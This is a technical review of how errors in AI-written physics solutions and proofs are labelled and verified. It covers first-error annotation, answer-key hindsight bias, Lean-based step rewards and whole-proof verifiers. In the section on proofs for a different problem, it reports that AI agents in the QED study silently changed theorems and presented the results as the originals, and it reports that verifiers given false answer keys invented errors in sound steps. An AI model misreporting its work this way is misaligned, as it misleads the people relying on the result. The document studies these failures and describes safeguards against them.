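AdvancedMathBench separates small slips from the errors that make a proof fail. Another 2026 scheme, for physics, counts all false claims as errors, even minor ones, and counts nothing else. A hopeless method, a skipped derivation and an irrelevant remark are not errors if what they state is true. Even so, every solution with a wrong answer received an error label at a numbered step.

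Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once in numbered steps, with the answer in the last step. The researchers labelled the final answer and the first false step separately because they wanted to know whether a verifier that has the right answer gets better at checking reasoning or only compares conclusions.

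| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

### Only false claims count

The first error is the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning.

| What the step does | Error? |
|---|---|
| Tries a method that the solution then drops | No |
| Makes a false claim while trying such a method | Yes |
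| Leaves out a derivation, or makes a plausible claim without support | No |
| States something true but irrelevant | No |
| States something false but irrelevant | Yes |
| Makes a mistake that a later step corrects | Yes |

For example, a model may apply conservation of energy correctly, find that it doesn't help and try something else. This is not an error, but applying the law incorrectly would be, even if the model then abandoned the approach.

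The rule is unusually lenient towards dead ends. It passes true steps that PRM800K's labellers could reject for being unreasonable or going in circles. *TrajAudit* (2026), which labels failures by coding agents, takes a middle position. Its annotators don't mark an agent for exploring several hypotheses, but they do mark the step where it settles on a flawed direction. Under the physics rule, a solution that settles on a hopeless method has no error until it states something false.

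An omission also doesn't count as an error until a step presents the partial answer as the full one. That step is then the first error, as under PRM800K's rule for incomplete answers.

However, the rule also marks false statements that make no difference to the result. Of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, 8 had the error in an exploratory branch or explicitly corrected it, 7 had it in a side remark, and 7 made a slip in algebra or arithmetic that didn't affect the result. Wu and colleagues treat corrected mistakes the opposite way, counting the original step as correct if the later revision is sound.

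Only two of the 24 had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. One question asked, in part, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but the model argued about the wrong quantity. If the amplitude does decrease, an annotator can call this step false only by reading it as a claim that the amplitude determines the answer.

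### A misread height and a decisive mistake

The annotators' instructions included an example with two mistakes. In the problem, a body starts from height R, but step 2 of the solution puts it at 2R, and the solution then uses 2R consistently. Step 2 is the first error, although a separate mistake about a relative displacement in step 7 determines the numerical answer.

Suppose the height cancels out of the final formula. Correcting step 7 would then fix the answer, but correcting only step 2 would not. The label correctly shows that the solution misstates the problem, but it doesn't identify the step that made the answer wrong. AdvancedMathBench's annotators could list step 2 as recoverable and step 7 as fatal.

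Yeadon and colleagues chose to mark the earliest false claim because they consider judgements about how much each mistake affected the answer less reliable. An annotator can check step 2 against the problem, but to blame step 7, they would have to work out what the answer would have been without each mistake.

They didn't test whether annotators agree less about decisive steps, and evidence from another field is mixed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) labels the critical error in AI agents' long tasks. Its annotators' agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.674 on another with longer runs and more code. People can therefore agree on a decisive mistake in some settings, but an agent's actions often have visible effects, which may make blame easier to assign than in a derivation.

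### A step for every wrong answer

Yeadon and colleagues' annotation rules allowed for solutions with a wrong answer and no clearly locatable error, but their final data contains none. ProcessBench has none either, because Zheng and colleagues removed them. Yeadon and colleagues report no such filter, so the absence of such solutions from their data is better evidence that annotators can find a false step in a solution with a wrong answer.

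It is also what the soundness argument predicts, since the last numbered step gives the answer. But annotators didn't always have to mark it. When verifiers had the right answer, 34.7% of their verdicts on flawed solutions put the error after the labelled step. No step comes after the last one, so at least about a third of the labels must be on earlier steps.

The choice of questions also helped keep the data free of solutions with a wrong answer but no mistake in their reasoning. During labelling, the researchers dropped 11 questions, some of which had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed 10^7, but 10^6 is equally standard, so a solution that used 10^6 would be marked wrong even if its reasoning had no mistake. The researchers also corrected the reference answers to 14 of the 79 questions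 they kept.

The labellers had the reference answer, and someone who knows that a solution's final answer is wrong has good reason to keep looking until they find a false step. A reader without the reference answer might not have found all 83 errors. Without it, the two best verifiers, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected only 73% and 77% of the 107 flawed solutions. They probably missed some real errors, but some of the labelled steps may look false only in hindsight.

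In their reading-comprehension study, Chu and colleagues had annotators judge each step before seeing the submitted or reference answer. Of the 484 responses with wrong answers, 132 (27%) had no unsound step. The difference between 27% and zero doesn't measure the effect of hindsight, though, because Chu and colleagues didn't count the submitted answer as a step.

### How often labellers chose the same step

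Yeadon and colleagues collected two independent sets of labels. Physicists produced one set, covering 174 of the 237 solutions. For the other, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude then gave a final verdict. The lead author combined the two sets, settling disagreements without seeing which set each label came from.

The table shows how often the physicists and the AI models agreed, along with agreement between pairs of annotators in an earlier pilot. In the pilot, six people labelled 18 solutions.

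| Judgement | Agreement in the pilot | Physicists and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step contains the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |

When both sides named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with the 15.1% expected from random choices. In the pilot, agreement rose to 64.3% when a neighbouring step also counted as a match. The biggest source of disagreement there was how to treat exploratory reasoning, even with a rule limited to false claims.

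The figures also suggest that the missing combination may have occurred before the labels were finalised. Both sides and the final label matched on 19 solutions, so the 51.4% is probably 19 out of 37. If the physicists labelled a typical sample, about 61 of their 174 solutions had wrong answers, and at least one side failed to name a step for more than 20 of those. That last figure is an estimate from the published percentages.

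### A rating for the whole solution

Annotators in the pilot also rated each solution's coherence, which could in principle capture a flaw that doesn't belong to any step. But 92.2% of the 103 coherence judgements had the same value, so Yeadon and colleagues concluded that the rating carried almost no information and dropped it. They also dropped the label for error type, because 74.5% of the error-type judgements fell into two categories.

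A separate label for the whole solution is therefore not necessarily informative. But a label that usually has the same value can still be useful if the flaw it marks is rare. In the study by Chu and colleagues, annotators found that the reasoning pursued what the question asked for in 94.0% of judgements, an even larger majority. They still agreed on this well beyond chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.739 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), about the same as the 0.726 for whether a step was sound.

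Only about 8 coherence judgements in the physics pilot differed from the majority, too few to show whether annotators could have learned to agree on them. The coherence question was also vaguer than the ones Chu and colleagues asked, and a solution can be coherent but still solve the wrong problem.

Experts' broad judgements aren't necessarily reliable. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five experienced markers grade physics essays. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.054 (1 would mean identical rankings). Essays have no single right answer, so markers could well agree more on physics solutions.

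### How a false answer produces an error

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much an answer key affects AI verifiers. They gave seven verifiers 50 solutions labelled as free of errors, each paired with a wrong answer to the same question from another model's solution. They told the verifiers that this answer was known to be correct, and asked them to find the first step that stated something false, not just check whether the final answers matched.

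Verifiers rejected sound solutions 58.0 percentage points more often when given the false answer than when given the true one. In 199 cases, a verifier accepted a solution when given the true answer but rejected it when given the false one. In 165 of these (82.9%), the verifier blamed an interior step instead of the conclusion.

The verifiers reasonably suspected an error. If the answer they received had been correct, the soundness argument would imply a false step somewhere in the solution. It wouldn't show which one, but the task required a step number, and the verifiers usually picked a sound step in the middle of the solution. They therefore turned a verdict on the whole solution into a precise label for an error that didn't exist. This assumes that the labellers hadn't missed any errors in those 50 solutions.

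A false answer key could also lead verifiers to accept solutions with real errors. The researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave the verifiers each solution's own answer as the correct one. The rejection rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a verifier without an answer key had found exactly the labelled error. It accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, but in only 2 when given the true one.

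In an earlier experiment, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues deliberately corrupted model solutions, for example by changing a sign or doubling a number, and gave them to AI markers. For five questions worth several marks, all five AI markers gave zero to fully correct work. The newer experiment shows that a verifier may also give a specific but mistaken reason for its verdict.

A verifier can also be misled after checking the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database. One of them had also received a false "expert" assessment, and that judge still failed the run.

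A wrong answer key is the most obvious danger for labelling. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. Even a correct key can lead a labeller to blame a true step if the real flaw is an omission, because the labeller knows the solution failed. ProcessBench's annotators also had reference solutions.

### Hindsight in human judges

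The false-answer experiment tested AI verifiers, but experiments in medicine have found a similar effect in people. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to assess decisions by trainee doctors in six fictional cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in how the patient fared. In both, the trainee failed to consider or test for another plausible diagnosis, such as a blood clot in the lung when the symptoms also suggested pneumonia.

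Supervisors' scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient didn't. Supervisors also made more critical comments after a bad outcome (2.35 per case versus 1.80), and about 97% of all comments concerned the trainee's process rather than the result. The omission was real in both versions, so the bad outcome only made supervisors judge it more harshly. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which physicians identified twice as many errors in the same reasoning when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

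Expertise may weaken this effect without removing it. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people descriptions of hospital incidents with different outcomes. The average rating of staff responsibility was 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. The effect was smaller among experts in patient safety.

One precaution is to have labellers judge the steps before they see the answer, as Chu and colleagues did. Yeadon and colleagues tried something similar with AI verifiers, which judged a solution without the answer and could then revise their verdict after seeing the correct one. The verifiers located 41.8% of the first errors exactly, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. The researchers didn't test whether judging first also keeps a verifier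 from being misled by a false answer.

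## Formal proofs: steps checked by machine and strategies that go nowhere

When the physicists and the AI models both found an error in a physics solution, they picked the same step only about half the time. Such disagreements disappear if a model writes its proof in Lean, the proof checker used for LeanPRM's labels, because Lean either accepts a step or rejects it. But Lean doesn't check whether the accepted steps bring the proof closer to completion.

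A Lean proof starts from a goal, the statement to prove. The author writes a series of commands called tactics. A tactic can add a fact that follows from known ones, or replace the goal with simpler goals that together imply it. The proof is complete when no goals remain. A tactic that produces no error is locally valid.

An accepted tactic can still leave a goal that can't be proved. If the goal is "A or B", the tactic `left` replaces it with A, which is valid because proving A would be enough. But if only B is true, the new goal is false, and the proof's author has to undo the tactic. Reasoning forward from known facts never removes an option in this way.

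### Turning Lean's verdicts into rewards

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained models on Lean's verdicts about individual tactics. The method needs no human labels and, unlike rollout labels, no sampled endings. The model writes four proofs of each theorem, and every tactic gets one of three rewards:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
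- −0.05 if the proof fails and the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic is the first error or comes after it

The last rule applies even to later tactics that Lean accepts, because Kim and Yun treat everything after an error as based on an invalid beginning. The rewards are therefore first-error labels in numerical form.

The method combines them with an outcome reward g, which is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a failed one. Let m be the average of g over the four proofs and s its standard deviation. Every token in a proof gets the training signal (g − m)/s. The first token of each tactic also gets the tactic's reward minus m. This token usually names the tactic, so it is where the model chooses its next step.

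The table shows the combined signal at that first token. If all four proofs fail, s is 0, and the usual implementation sets the outcome part to 0.

| Tactic | Signal if one of the four proofs succeeds | Signal if all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | 2.25 | – |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.85 | −0.10 |

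When one of the four proofs succeeds, the position of the error matters little, because nearly all of the signal depends on whether the whole proof passed. The tactic rewards are the only signal left if all four fail.

Useless tactics in a successful proof get the full reward. If a proof stops with goals still open but no tactic has failed, every tactic gets −0.05. ProcessBench excluded solutions like this, which fail without a wrong step.

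Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems. The table gives the results for one of them, STP-Lean, on miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics theorems. A theorem counts as proved if Lean accepts at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
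|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Both rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Both rewards, −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

With 64 attempts, adding tactic rewards to the outcome reward raised the miniF2F score by 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 test theorems. The second model gained 0.4 points on the same test. Many of the scores varied by half a point or more between repeated evaluations.

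The last row is a control that gives every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so the position of the first error has no effect on training. It still beat outcome-only training on miniF2F, so part of the improvement there came from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Using the error's position helped on ProofNet but had mixed results on miniF2F.

These scores are also far below the current state of the art. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of research problems stated in Lean, reports that the best systems now solve more than 99% of miniF2F.

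### Nine true facts that don't help

Kim and Yun also describe a failed proof in which their rewards miss the main fault. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns a function f from integers to integers that satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b. The task is to show that f is either 0 everywhere or of the form f(z) = 2z + c.

One way to solve it is to choose a value for a but leave b general:

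1. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b).
2. Setting a = 1 gives f(f(b + 1)) = f(2) + 2f(b).
3. Using b + 1 in place of b in the first equation gives f(f(b + 1)) = f(0) + 2f(b + 1).
4. Comparing the last two equations gives f(b + 1) − f(b) = (f(2) − f(0))/2.

The difference between neighbouring values is therefore constant, so f(z) = kz + c for some k and c. Substituting this into the original equation leaves only the two allowed forms.

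The model instead substituted all nine pairs made from 0, 1 and 2 for a and b. It simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with integers. Lean accepted every tactic before `omega`, which failed. Kim and Yun explain that `omega` can't handle a goal with quantifiers and an unknown function.

No other tactic could have finished the proof from those nine equations alone, because a function with f(0) = f(1) = f(2) = f(3) = f(4) = 0 and f(5) = 1 satisfies all of them but has neither of the required forms.

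Kim and Yun say their method penalises `omega` but not the earlier tactics, yet their formula gives those tactics −0.05. A good opening followed by a mistake would also get −0.05, so the reward can't distinguish the nine substitutions from the first line of the solution above. The formula also gives −0.1 to every tactic after `omega`, although those tactics deal with the converse, which doesn't rely on the failed part of the proof.

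Lean can't detect the problem because it checks only whether each fact follows from the equation, and all nine do. A perfect test of whether the goal is still provable would catch a bad use of `left`, but it would also accept these substitutions, since the original equation remains available. Marking them as poor choices would require estimating a particular prover's chance of success, as a rollout label does.

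Kim and Yun's theoretical model of their rewards leaves out this possibility. It treats the chance of success as the product of the chances that each remaining tactic avoids an error. Every accepted tactic removes a factor, so the chance of success can't fall before the first error. On this model, nine useless facts bring the proof closer to completion. Kim and Yun offer the model as a way to interpret their rewards, not as a guarantee.

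The outcome reward penalises the useless substitutions, but it penalises every other token in the failed proof equally. Over many attempts, it can still teach a model to avoid a poor opening if other openings succeed more often. But if all four attempts at a hard problem fail, the outcome reward contributes nothing, and the useless substitutions get half the penalty of the tactic that failed.

### Students without a plan

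In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to feedback from Lean. Their system, LeanSide, lets students write proofs in ordinary language. Language models translate each claim into Lean, try to prove it and translate the result back.

If every claim passes, LeanSide tries to prove the whole theorem from them, using a library of lemmas based on the course's marking scheme. If this fails, the student sees a translated version of Lean's error. If it succeeds but needs more than two lemmas from the marking scheme, LeanSide treats the proof as incomplete and suggests a next step, without marking any existing step as wrong.

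The researchers offered 14 questions over 13 weeks in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. They analysed individual two-hour sessions with 23 students, none of whom knew enough Lean to write a proof in it. Students spent the first 90 minutes writing and revising proofs without AI tools, explaining their thinking as they went, and then had an interview.

Experts judged the 137 proofs that students submitted. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained a wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. So 30% of the 81 unsuccessful proofs had no wrong step to mark, although many were drafts that the student meant to continue.

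The researchers also examined 87 revisions. In 25 cases, students got stuck or went in the wrong direction:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accurate feedback that was hard to understand | 16 |
| No overall strategy for the proof | 7 |
| Trouble judging or acting on feedback about one step | 2 |

Students without a strategy typically submitted reasoning that was far from a complete proof. LeanSide then usually failed to complete it because of some incidental requirement, so the student received a low-level error instead of learning that the plan was missing. One student restated several given conditions and got a message about a "conjugate transpose", a term for complex matrices, although the course used only real numbers. When the student resubmitted the same text, LeanSide completed the proof and gave a useful hint. The feedback thus depended on whether the automatic prover happened to succeed,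 much as a rollout label depends on the completer.

Experts also rated whether messages identified the fault as a human collaborator would. They approved 61 of 97 messages about single steps, but only 3 of 13 error messages about incomplete proofs. They approved 11 of the 13 next-step hints.

Listing every fact that might be relevant didn't help students either. LeanSide couldn't separate useful facts from merely true ones. When its library didn't cover a true but irrelevant fact, LeanSide sometimes failed to prove it and marked it as unverified, which led students to think it was false. A proof that Lean rejects doesn't work, but the claim may still be true.

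Some of these problems come from the design. The model that writes the feedback sees the Lean code and the error but not the student's proof, because the researchers wanted to isolate what Lean contributes. A tutor who reads the proof could comment on the plan. The study also had no comparison group, and seven cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Still, Guo and colleagues describe the same limitation that Kim and Yun found. Students on an unproductive path could write several correct steps before the first incorrect one, and LeanSide marked only the incorrect step. Guo and colleagues suggest adding a separate method for generating strategic hints.

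### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks only the formal version of a claim, so a mistake in translation can hide a mistake in the mathematics. Of the 117 incorrect steps that students wrote, LeanSide translated 22 into something the student hadn't meant. A common cause was that the translating model corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose, because the Lean statement wouldn't compile otherwise. Wang and colleagues, who developed FaithSieve, therefore treat a Lean result as strong evidence about a written step only if the translation is faithful and tests the same inference.

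If a model writes its proof directly in Lean, its steps need no translation, but someone still has to translate the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five widely used sets of Lean problems and finds many statements that don't match the originals. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version includes only the inequality. A model can prove this version without any failed tactics and never find the equality cases. In another problem, the translated assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them.

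An outcome reward can't correct for this, because it uses the same formal statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found oversimplified statements in one of the benchmarks that Kim and Yun used, and a model that proves one of them gets full credit. Mistranslation can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

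An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful translations. Three were weaker than intended, which made the problem easier, seven were at least as hard as the originals, and four were unprovable. The project has corrected 291 mistranslations in total. People also inspect any proof of an open conjecture to check that it settles the intended question.

The intended question isn't always clear. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124, one of the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class the Lean version as a mistranslation that made the problem easier. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, said in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle's proof correctly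 settled the easier one. The harder version, from the original 1996 paper, appeared to remain open.

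## Verifiers and proof systems that look beyond the single step

Lean accepts valid steps even when they don't help prove the goal, so it can't detect a bad plan. A language model that checks solutions could in principle. *AdvancedMathBench* counts the strategy-level errors that two verifiers missed but not the total number of such errors, so the share they missed is unknown. Planting a known number of these errors in correct solutions would make that share measurable. Researchers have also built verifiers that read later steps, the whole proof or the original problem statement before giving a verdict.

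### Errors planted in the plan

In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning steps into six kinds of move and planted errors in each. They trained a model to write solutions with each step tagged by kind, and kept only those with a right final answer and no step that GPT-4o found wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote the solutions to include a particular type of error, such as a plan that omits a necessary subproblem, and listed the steps that were now wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed examples that seemed implausible or had the wrong type of error. This left 2,995 flawed solutions covering 20 types of error.

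The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. Random guessing gets 50. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter PRM with a general reasoning model, using simple averages over the error types for each move.

| Move | Average position of first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem in other terms | 1.5 | 60 | 65 |
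| Splitting it into subproblems or making a plan | 3.0 | 57 | 65 |
| Gathering relevant facts and definitions | 3.1 | 59 | 67 |
| Drawing a conclusion from a premise | 5.4 | 71 | 79 |
| Checking earlier steps | 6.9 | 66 | 75 |
| Combining results into a final conclusion | 7.2 | 79 | 81 |

Both models did worst on the three moves that set up a solution. Li and colleagues suggest that PRM training data contains many deductions but few plans. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between planning and deduction appeared in almost every model the team tested.

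The position of the errors could also explain much of this gap. Solutions average 8.7 steps, and an error in the first or second step usually makes several later steps wrong. A checker that marks only the last two steps of an eight-step solution scores 100 if those are the only wrong steps, but 73 if the last four are wrong. A checker that marks errors late will therefore seem bad at judging plans, and both models in the table did tend to mark errors later than they occurred.

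Omissions show the same pattern. The PRM scored 62 when a plan lacked a subproblem, 67 when a deduction lacked a premise, and 75 when the final summary lacked a needed result. The benchmark doesn't include the same error at different positions, so it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the kind of move.

Every planted error also has a step number, because GPT-4o had to list at least one wrong step. In one example, the model has to solve a differential equation. Its plan in step 2 omits using a known point to find the constant C, so C is never determined and the final answer is wrong. The PRM flagged step 5 but not step 2, which Li and colleagues count as missing the root cause. But the model could still have found C in a later step. Under OpenAI's rule for incomplete answers, a labeller would accept a plan like this and mark the answer as wrong, much as the PRM did.

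The benchmark therefore tests whether a verifier flags a written plan that is wrong or incomplete. It doesn't include solutions that follow a bad plan without stating it, or solutions that fail even though every step is acceptable.

### Judging a step by what comes after it

An ordinary PRM judges each step from the problem and the solution so far, so it can't know whether the model will return to a case it has set aside. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a PRM that also reads the rest of the solution. For each step, its input is:

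- the problem
- the earlier steps, with the PRM's own verdicts on them
- the step itself
- all later steps

The PRM writes four short checks before it gives a verdict on a step: whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether its logic and calculations are right. It then adds the verdict to the input for the next step.

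In the first stage of training, a much larger teacher model planted errors in solutions to 80,000 problems and wrote the four checks for the PRM to imitate. Half of these examples had a step that contradicted earlier ones, and an eighth had a step that drifted from the goal. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 examples from PRM800K, rewarding the PRM when its verdict matched the human label.

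PRM800K's solutions stop at the first error, so the teacher had to write the later steps. The researchers kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. The second stage therefore has no examples in which a model makes a mistake and then recovers.

On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter GPRM scored 74.3 and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. An earlier 7-billion-parameter PRM, GenPRM, also scored 74.3, and recent frontier models score around 85. GPRM beat GenPRM by more on PRMBench, a benchmark with planted errors that tests verdicts on all steps. The two GPRM versions scored 73.9 and 74.6, and GenPRM scored 67.4.

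Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the design, using the 4-billion-parameter version after its first training stage:

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Without later steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Without verdicts on earlier steps | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Without later steps or earlier verdicts | 57.0 | 66.2 |
| Without the check against the problem | 64.7 | 69.9 |

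Removing the later steps lowered the score by 16.0 points on ProcessBench but only 1.3 on PRMBench. The researchers explain that a PRM without later steps often mistakes an exploratory step that the solution later uses successfully for the first error. In their analysis, adding later steps reduced the share of first errors placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

The later steps also include the final answer, so GPRM could take the shortcut that ProcessBench allows and compare that answer with its own, looking for an error only if they differ. A test that hid only the final answer would show how much of the 16 points comes from this comparison, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Believing that a solution failed can also lead a verifier to blame a sound step, as happened in the physics experiment with false answer keys.

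### What later steps can and can't reveal

In the counting problem, the correct and failed solutions share the step "50 + 33 = 83", and only the next line shows whether the model corrects for the overlap. A verifier that reads ahead can distinguish the two cases and explain what went wrong.

But a first-error label gives no credit for marking the addition as an error. GPRM was trained on such labels, so it should accept the addition in both solutions. Later steps can show which earlier choice caused the failure, but training rewards GPRM for using that information only to match the label.

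Reading ahead doesn't help GPRM at the last step, where its input includes the same steps as an ordinary PRM's. If a solution contains no false statements but stops too soon, GPRM must either label the last step incorrect or accept the whole solution. Its check against the problem might lead it to label the step incorrect. Removing that check lowered the ProcessBench score by 7.6 points, but ProcessBench has no solutions of this kind.

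GPRM also can't score a solution that a model is still writing. Some search methods generate eight candidates for the next step, score them and continue from a good one. With GPRM, the model first has to complete all eight solutions. This increased the number of tokens by 71.7% and the running time by 42.4%, while average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 55.0%. When the solutions were already complete, reading the later steps added only 10% to 16% to the token count.

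Completing the candidates brings back a weakness of rollout labels. GPRM's judgment of an unfinished step may depend on which continuation the model happens to write, and a poor continuation could make a good step look useless.

### Reading the assembled proof

A long research proof can be invalid even if a reviewer would pass each section on its own. For example, one section might prove a lemma for the natural numbers starting from 1, while another counts 0 as a natural number and applies the lemma to it.

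*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that looks for such faults. Language models first explore several strategies, and one model then decides whether a strategy is ready to become a proof. It can approve a strategy with a difficult unproved lemma, as long as the lemma is precisely stated and has a clear role and a plausible route to a proof. If a gap might force the whole approach to change, the models keep exploring. The system can therefore reject a hopeless plan before there are any proof steps to label.

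Once a strategy passes, the system divides the proof into sections and records which ones depend on which. A reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it relies on. If a section fails, the system rewrites only that one.

Separate verifiers then read the original problem and the complete proof. They look for omitted cases, definitions that change between sections, lemmas used under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that doesn't match the problem. They must read to the end even if they find a fatal gap early. The system merges their reports without taking a majority vote, so one specific fatal defect is enough to reject the proof.

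The reports also locate the defects. If two sections don't fit together, the report identifies both the section that proves a result and the one that misuses it, whereas a first-error label could mark only one of them.

After a rejection, the system revises the proof if the strategy still looks viable and returns to exploration if it doesn't. It passes the failed proof and the verifiers' objections to the next attempt. A shared record also lists failed approaches, where each one broke down, and the conditions under which a variant might still work.

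Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 54.0% of the theorems in TCS-Bench, a set of 300 tasks from theoretical computer science papers, when used in the system, and 30.3% without the system. The system also explores strategies, writes many drafts and uses far more computation, so this gain doesn't show how much the final verifiers contribute.

### When the proof is for a different problem

Models sometimes prove an altered version of a problem without saying so. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents tested on research problems changed quantifiers, strengthened assumptions, weakened conclusions or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. In ComBench, a wrong target was the main reason for 20.0% of failures, although that figure includes some ordinary wrong answers.

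For example, a model asked to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n might write "Let n be a positive integer" and give a valid proof for that case. If it ends with "so the claim holds for every positive integer n", no step is false. A reader who compares this conclusion with the problem can see that it leaves out zero and the negative integers, without checking the algebra.

Some PRMs would be poorly suited to this comparison. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from a small PRM's input and had it choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%. The PRM did make some use of the question, since its scores changed more when the researchers altered the question's numbers or substituted a question from another problem. But it may miss a change from "every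 integer" to "every positive integer", which leaves all the numbers the same.

An and colleagues also found that a single verifier often missed critical issues when it had to check the problem statement, the citations, the structure and every step at once. Their system, QED, splits these checks between two verifiers, neither of which has access to the prover's private reasoning.

The structural verifier first compares the original problem word by word with what the proof actually proves, and rejects the proof if it finds any discrepancy. It then checks that the proof covers every part of the problem, that its sources contain the results it cites, and that its intermediate goals together establish the main claim. A detailed verifier checks the individual steps only if the proof passes all of these tests. A proof for positive integers only would therefore fail before the detailed verifier looked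 for a first incorrect step.

In QED's mode for harder problems, another agent decides what to do after a rejection. It can have the prover fix the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new one. An and colleagues introduced these options because models often abandoned a plan at the first difficult step, when only the execution needed work. Of the 13 runs they list in this mode from projects that QED solved, three needed a completely new plan.

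Seven groups of experts supplied 18 research projects, and QED solved five. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is encouraging, but a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. Several of the proofs may also come from the same project, which would weaken the evidence. The result doesn't show how many sound proofs QED rejected.

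Comparing statements word by word can't detect a badly posed problem. In one project, QED had to construct a function satisfying certain conditions, and it produced one with a complete proof. Experts then found that the function was a degenerate case their conditions had failed to exclude. After they strengthened the conditions, QED found a suitable function.

### No test isolates the whole-proof check

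Neither Lin and colleagues nor An and colleagues report results with the whole-proof check removed. An and colleagues did remove other parts of QED on two probability problems, each requiring an easier lower bound and a harder upper bound. One of these parts was a rule that made the prover mark and fully explain its most difficult original steps. Without it, the prover worked out the lower bound but only sketched the upper one. An and colleagues didn't remove the comparison with the original problem or merge the two verifiers. Broader tests were impractical because experts had to review every new proof.

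Lin and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They ran Stellar Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then chose one of the two proofs for each problem. The better run alone solved 55.0% of the problems. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier to choose raised this to 64.7%, so its verdicts help distinguish good proofs from bad ones. Using eight new critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash instead raised it to 71.0%. Neither result shows which faults the verifiers detected.

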